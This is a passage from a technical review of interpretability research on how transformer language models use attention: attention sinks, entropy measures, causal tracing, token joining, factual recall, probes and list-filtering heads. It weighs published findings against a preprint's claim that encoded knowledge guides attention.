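The mechanism starts with the causal mask. The first position can attend only to itself, so in every head its output depends only on its own value vector, while later positions receive a mixture of value vectors. According to *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025), the first attention layer uses this difference to separate the first token from the rest, and a small set of neurons then gives its hidden state an extremely large norm. If a text consists of one word repeated, however, every position mixes identical value vectors and gets the same result as the first. In LLaMA and Mistral models, all the positions then look like first tokens,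 which explains why Gu and colleagues found no head with a sink at the actual first token.

A long hidden state does not by itself produce a high attention score, because the model rescales the vectors before it computes queries and keys. In LLaMA3-8B, the first token's keys are shorter than those of other tokens. They still score highly with most queries because a dot product also depends on the angle between the two vectors, and the first token's keys point in nearly the same direction as most queries.

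Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, tested the mechanism in LLaMA3 8B by removing what the feed-forward part of the first layer adds to the beginning-of-sequence token. This token's hidden state normally grows to at least a hundred times the length of other tokens' hidden states, but after the removal it stayed within twice their length. The share of attention heads with a sink fell from between 0.85 and 1.0 to zero at every depth.

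This is good evidence that what an early layer writes into a token's hidden state can influence attention in later layers, and Lei and Cooper's explanation requires an effect of this general type. Here, however, the most heavily attended token in the text is the least informative about the question, and its hidden state marks it as a sink without involving any knowledge of the subject.

Sinks probably do something useful. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks keep information from mixing too much. If every head in every layer blended the whole text into each position, the hidden states would become more and more alike. A head that attends to the first token adds very little to the hidden state, because that token's value vector is usually small. When the researchers changed one word of a text given to Gemma 7B, for instance "greatest"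 to "best", the change spread much further through the other hidden states if the beginning-of-sequence token was missing.

### How much attention sinks take at each depth

In GPT2-Medium, the first token receives 52% of all attention and is the most attended token in 76% of position-head pairs, according to *From Attention to Activation* (2024). Barbero and colleagues report that the first token receives almost 80% of attention in a typical prompt in Llama 3.1 405B.

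Xiao and colleagues averaged attention scores over 256 short sentences in Llama-2-7B. They found that layers 0 and 1 favoured recent tokens, while every layer above them attended heavily to the first token. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) finds that this concentration on the first token, called an attention sink, appears in this model at exactly the layer where the norm of the first token's hidden state becomes very large.

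Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues observed three phases in six models with between 410 million and 8 billion parameters. In roughly the first 20% of the layers, attention is spread widely. From 20% to 85%, sinks dominate, and nearly all heads have one. In the last 15%, the hidden states of other tokens become about as long as the first token's, sinks weaken, and many heads attend to their own position or the one before. The boundaries differ between models. In some, the first phase lasts only one layer, and in LLaMA3 8B the first token's hidden state is very long at almost every depth.

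Content words gain attention in the middle layers, which are also where the first token receives the most. Both can be true because the content words gain attention from other tokens or from a small part of the first token's share. *LayerCake* used the same version of Llama 2 in which Xiao and colleagues found heavy attention to the first token at every layer from 2 upwards. The rise in layers 5–16 therefore probably took place within a minority of the total attention. *LayerCake* describes the direction of these trends but does not state the shares.

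The weakening of sinks could also explain the late rise in attention to conceptual tokens, which *LayerCake* interprets as a return to the important words before the answer. The rise occurs in layers 28–31, the last eighth of the model, which falls within the phase where sinks weaken. Attention that the first token loses has to go to other tokens, so conceptual tokens may gain simply by receiving a share of it. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing whether conceptual tokens gained more than functional ones, relative to what each group had before. LLaMA 2 was not among the six models, so the timing of the phases may not carry over exactly.

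### Low entropy and an even spread

Sinks may also resolve a contradiction in Lei and Cooper's preprint. It describes attention in the later layers, apart from the final one, as more evenly distributed and lower in entropy. These two statements seem incompatible. The entropy of a set of attention weights is

H = −Σⱼ aⱼ ln aⱼ

It is zero if one token receives everything and reaches its maximum when all tokens receive the same. With ten tokens, the maximum is ln 10, or about 2.30. (The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms.)

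Suppose the first token is a sink that receives 0.91 of the attention in a later layer, while the other nine tokens receive 0.01 each. Suppose also that in a middle layer the sink receives 0.55, the element 0.15 and the attribute 0.12, and the other seven tokens share the remaining 0.18.

| | Middle layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the first token | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| Combined weight of element and attribute | 0.27 | 0.02 |
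| Entropy over all ten tokens | 1.53 | 0.50 |
| Share of element and attribute without the first token | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Entropy without the first token | 1.86 | 2.20 |

The later layer has much lower entropy than the middle layer because nearly all its attention goes to the first token, the sink. It spreads the rest evenly over the other nine tokens, whereas the middle layer favours the two key tokens. Leaving out the first token and rescaling the rest reverses the order, and the later layer's entropy then reaches ln 9, the maximum for nine tokens. The later layer's low entropy therefore reflects the sink rather than how its attention is spread over the words of the prompt.

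This explanation is an inference, since Lei and Cooper's text doesn't mention sinks or report the first token's weight at any layer. Measurements on closely related models fit only in part. Gu and colleagues found a sink in 99% of heads in LLaMA3-8B, so there is little doubt that the sink exists. But the explanation also requires the sink to be stronger in the later layers than in the middle ones. Gu and colleagues' figure doesn't show this, because it counts every head that gives the first token a weight above 0.3, whether the weight is 0.55 or 0.91. Lei and Cooper's exception for the final layer does fit, because a weaker sink there would raise the entropy.

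Averaging over heads is a second possible explanation, and both could be true. If one head puts all its attention on the first token and another puts all its attention on "magnesium", each has an entropy of zero, but their average gives each token 0.50 and has an entropy of 0.69. The entropy of an averaged map is never lower than the average entropy of the individual heads, and it is higher when their attention maps differ. High entropy in the middle layers might therefore mean that different heads attend sharply to different tokens, and the entropy would fall in the later layers if the heads all attend to the sink. Plotting the first token's weight and the entropy of individual heads for each layer would show how much each explanation contributes.

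### How averages and rescaling change the result

A head can attend to different kinds of tokens in different contexts. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-sequence token. In most texts, averaging its attention over positions would make it look like an ordinary attention-sink head.

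Heads that switch on and off like this can also distort a curve of average attention over depth. If a layer has 32 heads, and an active head gives the element a weight of 0.50 while an inactive one gives it 0.01, the average is 0.13 with eight active heads and 0.04 with two. A fall from 0.13 to 0.04 looks like a gradual weakening of attention to the element, but two heads still attend to it as strongly as before, and they may be enough to pass on what the model needs. The fall that Lei and Cooper saw in the later layers could be of this type, and so could the one in *LayerCake* if that study also averaged over heads.

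Averaging over prompts can also hide differences between them. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that sinks first appear at a fixed layer in each model, but that their strength in the middle and later layers varies with the prompt. In Pythia 410M, a small model, the early layers spread their attention almost equally widely for prompts with strong sinks and prompts with weak ones. Prompts from a single template, like Lei and Cooper's, may therefore give a curve that other sentences would not reproduce.

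Whether a study includes the first token can change which layer appears to concentrate most on a key token. Suppose the first token receives a weight of 0.60 in one layer and the key token 0.12, while in another layer they receive 0.90 and 0.05. By these original weights, the first layer attends more to the key token. If the first token is excluded and the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the key token's share is 0.30 in the first layer and 0.50 in the second. Both measures are valid, and a claim about "focus" could refer to either. The original weight indicates how much of the head's output comes from the key token's value vector, while the rescaled weight indicates how much attention the key token receives relative to the other remaining tokens.

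The studies treated special tokens differently. Ballout and colleagues removed them and rescaled. *LayerCake* kept the beginning-of-sequence token and counted it as punctuation. Lei and Cooper measured attention to all other tokens and did not mention leaving any out. The three studies' curves therefore can't be compared directly, even where they seem to agree.

Removing the first token may not eliminate all attention sinks in every model. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes additional sinks in some language models, which involve several tokens and have different properties from the one at the start. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work that found sinks at full stops and line breaks. If such a token remains in the data, it can still be mistaken for a key token.

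A group's share of attention also depends on how many tokens it contains. If each word of the question about Japan is one token, the text has ten tokens: four conceptual, four functional and two in the punctuation group (the first token and the question mark). Even attention would give the groups 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, so a conceptual share of 0.40 would show no preference. If instead the first token receives 0.70 and the other nine share the rest equally, the punctuation group gets 0.73 and the others 0.13 each, although the question mark gets no more attention than "the". Dividing each total by the number of tokens in the group would correct for size, but the first token would still inflate the punctuation average unless it had its own group.

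Group size is less of a problem when comparing layers, because the same questions have the same tokens at every depth. It can't explain why the conceptual share in *LayerCake* rises and falls across layers, but it could explain why one group appears to dominate another at a given layer.

### Models with weaker sinks

One way to avoid these problems is to study models that do not put surplus attention on a word of the text. Xiao and colleagues trained a small model with an extra, learnable token at the start of every text, which took over the role of the sink. They also tested a modified softmax that Miller had proposed in 2023:

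aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (1 + Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ))

The added 1 allows all the weights to be small at once. If a head gives three tokens a score of −5 each, the ordinary softmax assigns each a weight of 0.33, while the modified one assigns each less than 0.01. A high weight would then mean that the token matched the query well, not just better than the other tokens. The model with this softmax still relied on the first few tokens to some extent.

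In small models of about 60 million parameters, Gu and colleagues gave each head a learnable key that belonged to no token and had a value vector of zero. The sink moved entirely to this key, and the share of heads with a sink at the first token fell from 18% to zero, with practically no change in how well the model predicted text. They also replaced the softmax with a sigmoid function, which turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 without forcing the numbers to sum to 1. In a model with a billion parameters, this reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45% to 2.5%, though its predictions were slightly worse (a loss of 3.10 instead of 3.07). When they rescaled the small model's sigmoid weights to sum to 1, sinks returned, which supports the view that the fixed sum is at least part of the cause.

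*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) makes the stronger claim that some tasks, in which a model must respond to a trigger, require sinks in any softmax transformer. Sinks behave differently in masked diffusion language models, which start from a text full of blanks and fill them in over many steps. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites findings that sinks in these models move or vanish from step to step and that blocking the largest ones does little harm, so leaving out the first token would be the wrong correction for them.

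Lei and Cooper used Llama models with an ordinary softmax, as did *LayerCake*. Repeating either measurement on one of Gu and colleagues' modified models would show whether content words still gain attention in the middle layers when no word in the text has to receive the leftover attention.

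## Is the knowledge present at the key tokens before they are attended to?

Studies of factual recall suggest that the knowledge is usually present at the key tokens, at least in part, before they are attended to. When a model completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle", the hidden state at "Needle" typically contains enough information to produce the right answer several layers before the final position retrieves it. Lei and Cooper's preprint proposes that the knowledge comes before the attention and causes it. The timing is consistent with that order but does not establish causation.

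In research on factual recall, the subject is the thing a sentence is about (the Space Needle), the relation is the property in question (its location), and the attribute is the answer (Seattle). The subject and relation tokens are both key tokens, but most of the research concerns the subject.

"Before" is ambiguous here because the final position can attend to the subject from the first layer onward. Experiments can show in which range of layers the answer depends on that attention, and whether the subject's hidden state already encodes the knowledge by then.

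### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the hidden states that matter most when a model recalls a fact. They used GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, and 1,000 factual statements. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save every hidden state.
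2. Run it again with random noise added to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens, so that the model will probably get the answer wrong.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back one hidden state from the first run, and measure how much of the correct answer's probability returns.

The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the hidden state of the subject's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Hidden states at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect in the last layers, as expected, since the prediction comes from there.

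Most of the effect at the subject's last token came from the feed-forward parts. Restoring only their output recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention output. Meng and colleagues then restored hidden states while keeping the feed-forward outputs at that token fixed at their values from the noisy run. Restoring states from the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring states from higher layers helped almost as much as before. The low-layer states had evidently helped by giving the feed-forward parts above them the right input.

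Based on causal tracing, Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward parts of the middle layers recall facts about the subject at its last token, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. Causal tracing supports the first step better than the second, because it shows where restoring a state is enough to recover the answer, but not at which layers attention moves information from the subject to the final position.

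### Joining the pieces of a name

A model can't recall much about a subject until it has combined the tokens of the subject's name. GPT-2 splits "Pietro Mennea", the name of an Italian sprinter, into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea", none of which identifies him on its own. Because of the causal mask, only the last of these tokens can attend to all the others, which is why studies of recall focus on the subject's last token.

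In the first layer, a token can attend to a closely related one before any layer has encoded anything about either, because queries and keys there depend only on the tokens' initial vectors. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) calculated parts of the attention scores in GPT-2's first layer from the weights, without running the model on any text. One head gives high scores to attention from "Jackson" to "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". Other parts of the score favour nearby tokens, whatever they are.

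In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) artificially split words that are normally a single token in Llama 2 7B. They then compared the hidden state of the last piece near the top of the model with that of the intact word. The split "po" + "or" was very similar to "poor" (a cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 means the same direction), but "err" + "or" was much less similar to "error" (0.48).

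Pairs like this one share their last piece, so any difference must come from the first. For these pairs, Busigin and Pinter copied the attention output at the last piece from the successful run into the failed one. In layer 1, counting from 0, this closed 53% of the gap on average, and the last piece of "error" began to look like "poor". In pairs that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention thus brings a signal from the earlier piece, and the feed-forward part combines it with the last piece.

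Nearly all of the attention effect came from the value vectors of the first piece. Swapping queries, keys or attention patterns between the successful and failed runs changed very little. The last piece therefore attended to the first about equally strongly in both runs but received different information from it, so the two attention maps would have looked similar despite the different results.

Longer words take more layers to join, but not proportionally more. The hidden state contained at least 80% of what the model needed by layer 2 for words in two pieces and by layer 6 for words in six. Across twelve models from eight families, joining took 1 to 5 layers in models that encode position by rotating queries and keys, as Llama does, and 5 to 10 layers in models that learn a separate vector for each position, as GPT-2 does.

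Because the method needs an intact word for comparison, it provides no direct evidence about names that always take several tokens. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested real multi-token words by inserting the hidden state of a word's last token into a prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. With states from layers 5 to 7, Llama 2 7B reproduced the whole word in up to 64% of cases. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's hidden state worked.

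A hidden state can represent what a name refers to without preserving its spelling. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) reports that in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, the last token of a multi-token name loses information about the individual tokens in early layers. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) also concludes that the last token does not generally encode all the tokens of a name. But the last token's middle-layer states allowed better reconstruction of names (up to 64%) than the average of the tokens' initial vectors (51%), so they contain more than a blend of the tokens.

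### Enrichment, relation, extraction

Geva and colleagues worked out the order of the remaining steps in the 48-layer GPT-2 and in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They took prompts from CounterFact, Meng and colleagues' dataset of factual statements, and kept only those each model completed correctly, which left 1,209 for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J. A typical prompt is "Beats Music is owned by", with the answer "Apple".

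In the early layers, the subject's last token accumulates information about the subject, a process called enrichment. To measure this, Geva and colleagues converted the token's hidden state at each layer into a ranking of the vocabulary, as the logit lens does, and took the top 50 tokens. The attributes rate is the share of those 50 that also appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. For "Joe Montana", an American football player, the top tokens at layer 22 of GPT-J include "football", "NFL" and "quarterback".

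The rate at the subject's last token rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the other positions tested. The initial vectors already contain some of this information. The best single token of a name had an average rate of 19.3% in GPT-2 and 28.6% in GPT-J, but averaging the vectors of all its tokens gave 4.1% and 11.5%.

Most of the increase comes from the early feed-forward parts. Geva and colleagues set the output of ten consecutive feed-forward parts to zero at the subject's last token in GPT-2, starting in the early layers. This lowered the attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88%, while doing the same to the attention parts lowered it by less than 30%.

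Geva and colleagues used attention knockout to find when information about the relation and the subject reaches the final position. They blocked attention from that position in nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the tokens outside the subject, which express the relation, lowered the answer's probability by 35–45% at the layers where the effect was largest. These layers came before the critical layers for the subject, whether the prompt named the subject or the relation first.

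**Extraction.** Blocking attention to the subject's tokens reduced the probability most in the middle-to-upper layers, by up to 60%. The attributes rate at the subject is also high in these layers. Part of the drop is due to the first token, which often belongs to the subject in these prompts and receives attention regardless of its content. When attention to the first token was left intact, the largest drop was 40%, but the peaks for subject and relation stayed in the same order.

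To see what the final position receives, Geva and colleagues converted the output of each attention layer there into a ranking of the vocabulary. They counted an extraction whenever the top token was the answer the model went on to give. The table shows the percentage of prompts with at least one extraction:

| | GPT-2 | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output, nothing blocked | 68.2 | 76.7 |
| Attention output, subject's last token blocked | 37.7 | 41.1 |
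| Attention output, all subject tokens blocked | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| Feed-forward output | 31.3 | 41.0 |

Attention is thus the main means of extracting the answer, but not the only one. In 10.2% of the GPT-2 cases where a feed-forward part extracted the answer, no attention layer had done so.

The most relevant evidence on order comes from an experiment in which Geva and colleagues took the subject's hidden states from an early layer of GPT-2 and supplied them to the attention parts of later layers, as if enrichment had stopped there. The extraction rate fell by up to 50%. Doing the same at other positions had less effect, and most of the information needed at those positions was available after the first layer.

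So extraction depends on earlier processing of the subject, as the preprint's explanation requires. But an attention head computes both keys and values from the states it receives, so the experiment replaced both. The heads may have attended less to the subject because its keys were outdated, or they may have attended to it just as strongly but received less information from its values. Only the first would mean that encoded knowledge affects where the heads attend, and the extraction rate does not show which one happened.

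GPT-2 and GPT-J date from 2019 and 2021, and the roles of the feed-forward and attention parts may differ in newer models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early feed-forward parts are important in GPT-based models, but finds that in models based on Alibaba's Qwen family, factual associations lie more in the attention parts.

### When the earlier tokens stop mattering

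Ben Artzy and Schwartz identified where the process ends in four models from 2023: Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi 6B, which have 32 layers each, and Llemma 7B, which was trained for mathematics. The tasks were 194 questions about capital cities, 1,320 sums with single-digit numbers (for Llemma only), 1,000 questions from SQuAD, where the answer is in an accompanying paragraph, and summaries of 100 news articles.

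Another intervention freezes the hidden states of earlier tokens instead of replacing them with noise. Freezing at layer 15 means that every later layer uses the earlier tokens' hidden states as they were after layer 15. If this does no harm, the earlier tokens need no further processing, but the current position may still need information from them. It needs nothing more from them if replacing their hidden states with noise does no harm.

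The table gives the approximate layer from which the model did as well as without the intervention:

| Task | Model | Freezing | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Llama 2, Mistral, Yi | 15 | 20–25 |
| Sums | Llemma | 16 | last tenth of the layers |
| SQuAD | Llama 2 | 20 | 25–27 |
| SQuAD | Yi | 25 | never |
| SQuAD | Mistral | 30 | never |

On capitals, accuracy was close to chance when the intervention started before a certain layer, and improved sharply when it started later. That layer ranged from 8, for freezing in Llama 2, to 25, for one type of noise in Yi. On the news summaries, freezing from layer 20 did little harm to Llama 2's scores, but noise substantially lowered the scores of Llama 2 and Mistral.

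For capitals, the gap between the two columns is good evidence that the model finishes encoding the country's tokens before it finishes reading from them. From about layer 15, those tokens need no more processing, but the model still depends on their content for another five to ten layers. In those layers, it must be reading hidden states that already contain what it needs.

The freezing experiment changed all the earlier tokens, but another test changed only the country. In "What is the capital of Italy?", Ben Artzy and Schwartz replaced the hidden states of "Italy" at one layer with those of "France" from a different prompt. When the replacement was in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, the models answered "Paris". When it was in the top third, they answered "Rome", so by then the final position no longer depended on the country's tokens.

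The sums are an exception. Llemma still needed the content of the earlier tokens almost to the end, and removing attention from the upper layers reduced its accuracy to chance no matter how late the removal began. We therefore can't assume that tasks requiring calculation follow the sequence found for capitals. Reading a group number from "magnesium" is more like recalling a capital, but a question that compares two elements might not be.

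### Several paths to the same fact

Hochman and colleagues applied a form of freezing to the subject alone and tracked individual facts rather than average accuracy. For each of 2,000 CounterFact prompts per model, they found the earliest layer at which they could freeze the subject's hidden states without changing the answer. They then asked which layers up to that point were necessary.

Their example prompt is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", and the answer is "German". The search starts from the initial vectors for "Angela Merkel" and passes them through only some of the layers. At the layers it skips, the other tokens attend to hidden states from the same prompt with Bill Gates in place of Angela Merkel, where the answer would be "English". If the model still outputs "German", the skipped layers were not needed. The search skips as many layers as it can at each step, and the remaining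 layers form a path.

In a second search, Hochman and colleagues let the path end at any depth, which often produced an alternative:

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Qwen3 8B (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Main path: average final layer | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Main path: average length, counting the initial vectors | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
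| Alternative path: average final layer | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Alternative path: average length, counting the initial vectors | 9.47 | 10.47 |

The main paths end much earlier than layer 15, where freezing became harmless in Ben Artzy and Schwartz's capitals test. Both the models and the measures differ. Although the average is 4.61, a few facts took until layer 15 or even 20, and accuracy over a whole dataset returns to normal only when slow cases are finished too. Ben Artzy and Schwartz also froze the relation's tokens, which might need more layers.

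These results support early encoding but not a clean handover from encoding to attention. In 44.5% of LLaMA's main paths and 56.1% of Qwen's, the final hidden state of the path was not enough by itself. When Hochman and colleagues gave the later layers that state but left the earlier layers with information about Bill Gates, the model failed. Conflicting information could explain some of these failures. However, when they supplied the same state to every layer, so that no trace of Gates remained at the subject's position, the model still failed in 37.0% and 62.7% of cases. (This test has a weakness of its own, since early layers don't normally receive states from later ones.)

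Hochman and colleagues also tested whether a path layer only prepares the subject's state for the next layer or also passes information to other tokens. In 50.1% of LLaMA's main paths and 63.8% of Qwen's, at least one layer had to pass information to other tokens, so those tokens were already drawing on the subject while the model was still processing it. About 15% of all paths needed this as early as layer 0, which the researchers had not expected because the attribute should not exist yet. Perhaps the later tokens pick up part of the name there and process it themselves.

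The alternative paths also make it harder to say when a fact is encoded. If a fact can become available at layer 5 by one path and layer 14 by another, disabling one path doesn't show where the model keeps the fact. Hochman and colleagues suggest that this might help explain why Hase and colleagues found earlier that the best layer for editing a fact is often not the one that causal tracing identifies. Hochman and colleagues are unsure whether models use the alternative paths in normal operation or only under intervention. Their search was also greedy, taking the largest possible skip each time, so it may have missed some paths.

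### Is the answer itself in the hidden state?

A subject's hidden state can be enough for the model to answer correctly without containing the answer. Suppose that after layer 5 the state at "Merkel" only identifies the person. If an attention head in layer 18 turns that identity into "German", the model will still answer correctly when the subject's state is frozen at layer 5, even though nothing at "Merkel" encodes a language.

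Geva and colleagues found signs of such heads. They multiplied each head's value and output matrices to calculate which tokens the head would promote if it attended to a given subject token. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, some head had the answer among its top ten tokens. One head linked "iPod" to "Apple". In GPT-2, these links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. The calculation is approximate because it uses initial vectors, whereas the heads receive hidden states that earlier layers have changed.

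Attention extracts an answer when the answer is the top token in an attention layer's output. When this happened in GPT-2, the answer's average rank in the subject's hidden state was only about 1,000 out of some 50,000 tokens. That is near the top of the vocabulary, so the state favoured the answer, but the attention head still had to pick it out from many other candidates or add information of its own.

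To the extent that a head's weights supply the answer, the model adds the knowledge when the head attends to the key token. Before that, the token contains only what the head needs to look up the answer, so the knowledge is not "already encoded" there.

The paths in LLaMA 3.1 8B end early, which is compatible with this possibility. Kaplan and colleagues found that most words become readable from their last piece within 3 to 5 layers, about when the average path ends. Hochman and colleagues could reconstruct the subject's full name from the hidden states on only 12.9% of LLaMA's main paths and 9.1% of Qwen's, which counts against the possibility. But their test could miss hidden states that identify the subject without preserving the spelling of the name.

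There is some evidence that hidden states encode more than the identity of a chemical element. Lei and Cooper moved the model's answer towards the right atomic number using a hidden state they had calculated from the element's place in a spiral. Arbitrary labels for the elements would have no such layout. They intervened at layer 20 of 80, so the ordered information was usable a quarter of the way through the model.

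### What a probe can and cannot show

The attributes rate and the logit lens read hidden states through the model's own output step. They don't require training a probe, but they can miss information that an early layer stores in a different format. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that this limitation could partly explain the rise in their attributes rate, although they doubt it explains the whole trend.

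A trained probe can find more, but it may also learn more than the model has computed. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for this with control tasks, in which each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. No model can have encoded these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which label goes with which word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe with 95% accuracy on the real labels and 90% on the random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about what the hidden states encode.

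The random baseline in Lei and Cooper's plots would be this kind of control task if all the prompts about an element had the same random number.

Another safeguard is to test the probe on words it has never seen. Busigin and Pinter did this by keeping all examples of a word in the same part of the data. Their probe predicted whether a model would successfully join the pieces of a word. It scored 0.94 at layer 2 of Llama 2 7B, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With shuffled labels, it scored between 0.49 and 0.52.

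Researchers can also compare hidden states at different positions. Kaplan and colleagues trained a classifier to tell real words from made-up combinations of the same tokens. It reached 89% accuracy on the hidden state of the last token, but only 61% on the second-to-last. Common token sequences should have been recognisable at both positions, so the classifier was probably detecting the completed word.

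Low probe scores need the same caution. Busigin and Pinter trained a probe on isolated words and applied it to words in sentences. It worked well in the early layers but fell behind in deeper ones, where a probe trained on sentences still did well. The deeper layers still contained the information, but in a different direction from the one the first probe had learned.

None of these checks shows that the model uses what a probe finds. For that, an experiment has to remove the information and measure what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) did so in *Amnesic Probing*. If a linear probe finds a property along the direction w (a vector of length 1), one can subtract that part of the hidden state h:

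h′ = h − (h · w) w

The new state has no component along w, so that probe can no longer read the property from it. Another probe might still find the property along a different direction, so the procedure trains a new one and repeats the removal until no linear probe succeeds. Removing the same number of random directions serves as a control. In BERT, a probe's accuracy on a property did not reliably indicate how much removing that property affected the model's predictions.

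*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chemical Language Models*, presented at ICML in 2026, combines attention maps, probes and interventions to study MoLMFormer and SMI-TED, two models trained on molecules written as strings of characters. The models' attention, compared layer by layer with the geometry of the molecules, matched it only weakly and only in some respects. Probes nevertheless found directions for chemical properties in the hidden states, more cleanly in SMI-TED than in MoLMFormer. Interventions showed that both models use these directions, SMI-TED at an earlier layer.

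These models read molecular structures rather than sentences about elements, and their attention maps were compared with geometry, not key tokens. Even so, they are an example of models that encode and use chemical knowledge while their attention maps show little of the expected structure.

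## What makes a head select one token over another?

In some attention heads, a word's meaning determines how much attention it receives. When researchers change the category that a query or key encodes, attention moves to a different word. Lei and Cooper assumed this kind of effect in their preprint. Other heads select by order of mention or by the exact word. Even where meaning determines attention, the intermediate layers may have contributed little, because a word's initial vector can already contain its category.

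### Heads that filter a list

In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct picks an item from a list. Given "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen" and an instruction to find the fruit, the model answers "Peach". A small group of heads, which the researchers call filter heads, attend from the end of the prompt to whichever item meets the condition. Most of them are in the middle of the model's 80 layers.

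In their main experiment, they ran the model on a prompt to find the fruit in a list and saved a filter head's query at the last token. They then inserted this query into a run on a different list, where the task was to find the vehicle. The head normally attends to the vehicle, but with the inserted query it attends to the fruit in the new list. The fruit from the original list does not appear in the new one, so the query must encode something like "is a fruit".

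Changing one head is rarely enough to change the answer, because other heads compensate. Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore trained a mask to select which heads receive a transplanted query, with a penalty for selecting many. For object types, it selected 79 heads, less than 2% of the total. Replacing the queries in all 79 made the model prefer the item that fits the transplanted condition in 86.3% of 512 test cases. With 79 random heads, this almost never happened. The method still worked in 80% of cases when the original list contained no fitting item. Adding the queries for two categories, such as fruit and vehicle, produced a query that selected items from either category in 65% of cases.

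The researchers then used the heads they had found with object types for other conditions:

| Condition in the transplanted query | Answer follows the transplanted query |
|---|---|
| Type of object | 86.3% |
| Person's profession | 83.6% |
| Country of a landmark | 57.6% |
| Person's nationality | 50.4% |
| Rhymes with a given word | 4.1% |

The result for rhymes suggests that these heads select by meaning rather than sound. The nationality and landmark conditions are closer to factual recall, because the model has to know, for example, where Jet Li comes from. Scores in both conditions rose by about 10 percentage points when the prompt began with text that led the model to recall the relevant facts about the items. One would expect this increase if selection depended on knowledge encoded at the items. But the added text can also change other hidden states, and the score measures the answer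 rather than the attention weights.

The model also depends on these heads. When Sen Sharma and colleagues allowed the last token to attend only to the beginning-of-sequence token in the filter heads, accuracy at picking an item fell from 100% to 22.5%. Doing the same to random heads left it at 99.6%. Accuracy fell much less for counting the matching items (to 89.8%) and checking whether there were any (to 98.6%), so the model must have other ways of doing those tasks.

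To test the keys, they transplanted the query for "fruit" and also swapped the fruit's key with that of an unrelated item. The model then preferred the unrelated item in 78.3% of cases. This is partly arithmetic, since swapping two keys also swaps their attention scores, apart from any effect of position. The experiment also shows that the model's answer follows the attention. It can't show which part of the key matters, because a key may encode the word's identity as well as its category.

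### When the item already carries the result

In all these prompts the question comes after the list. When Sen Sharma and colleagues put the question first, transplanting queries between such prompts had almost no effect on the answer. The causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the model can use the question while processing the list only if the question comes first. With "Which one is a fruit?" already in context, the model can determine at "Peach" that this item fits and store the result there as a flag, which the last token then only has to find.

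They tested this by replacing every item's hidden states with those of the same word in a neutral text, which removes any flag but keeps the word. Accuracy fell to 46.1% when the question came first but stayed at 96.1% when it came last. They also planted a flag by copying an item's hidden states from a prompt in which that item was the right answer, and removed the flag from all the other items. When the question came first, the model tended to choose the flagged item even though it was not the right answer to the current question.

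Of the two mechanisms, the flag is closer to the preprint's idea of knowledge that is "already encoded", because the model has evaluated the item before the last token attends to it. Lei and Cooper's template also names the attribute before the element ("the group of magnesium is"), so the model could begin retrieving the group number at "magnesium". But the template contains only one element, so the map can't show whether a flag would guide how a head selects between elements.

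The mechanisms can also operate together. When the researchers took queries from prompts with the question first and inserted them into prompts with the question last, the queries still worked in 39.8% of cases. An attention map would show the same high weight on "Peach" whether the query carried the condition or the item carried the result.

### Isolating a category in queries and keys

Swapping a whole key leaves open what in the key the head responds to. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, developed a way to find the relevant part. It compares how a query relates to keys that match it on one feature and to keys that do not:

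1. Multiply every entry of a query q by every entry of a matching key k, which gives a matrix, and average these matrices over many pairs: C⁺ = E[q kᵀ | match].
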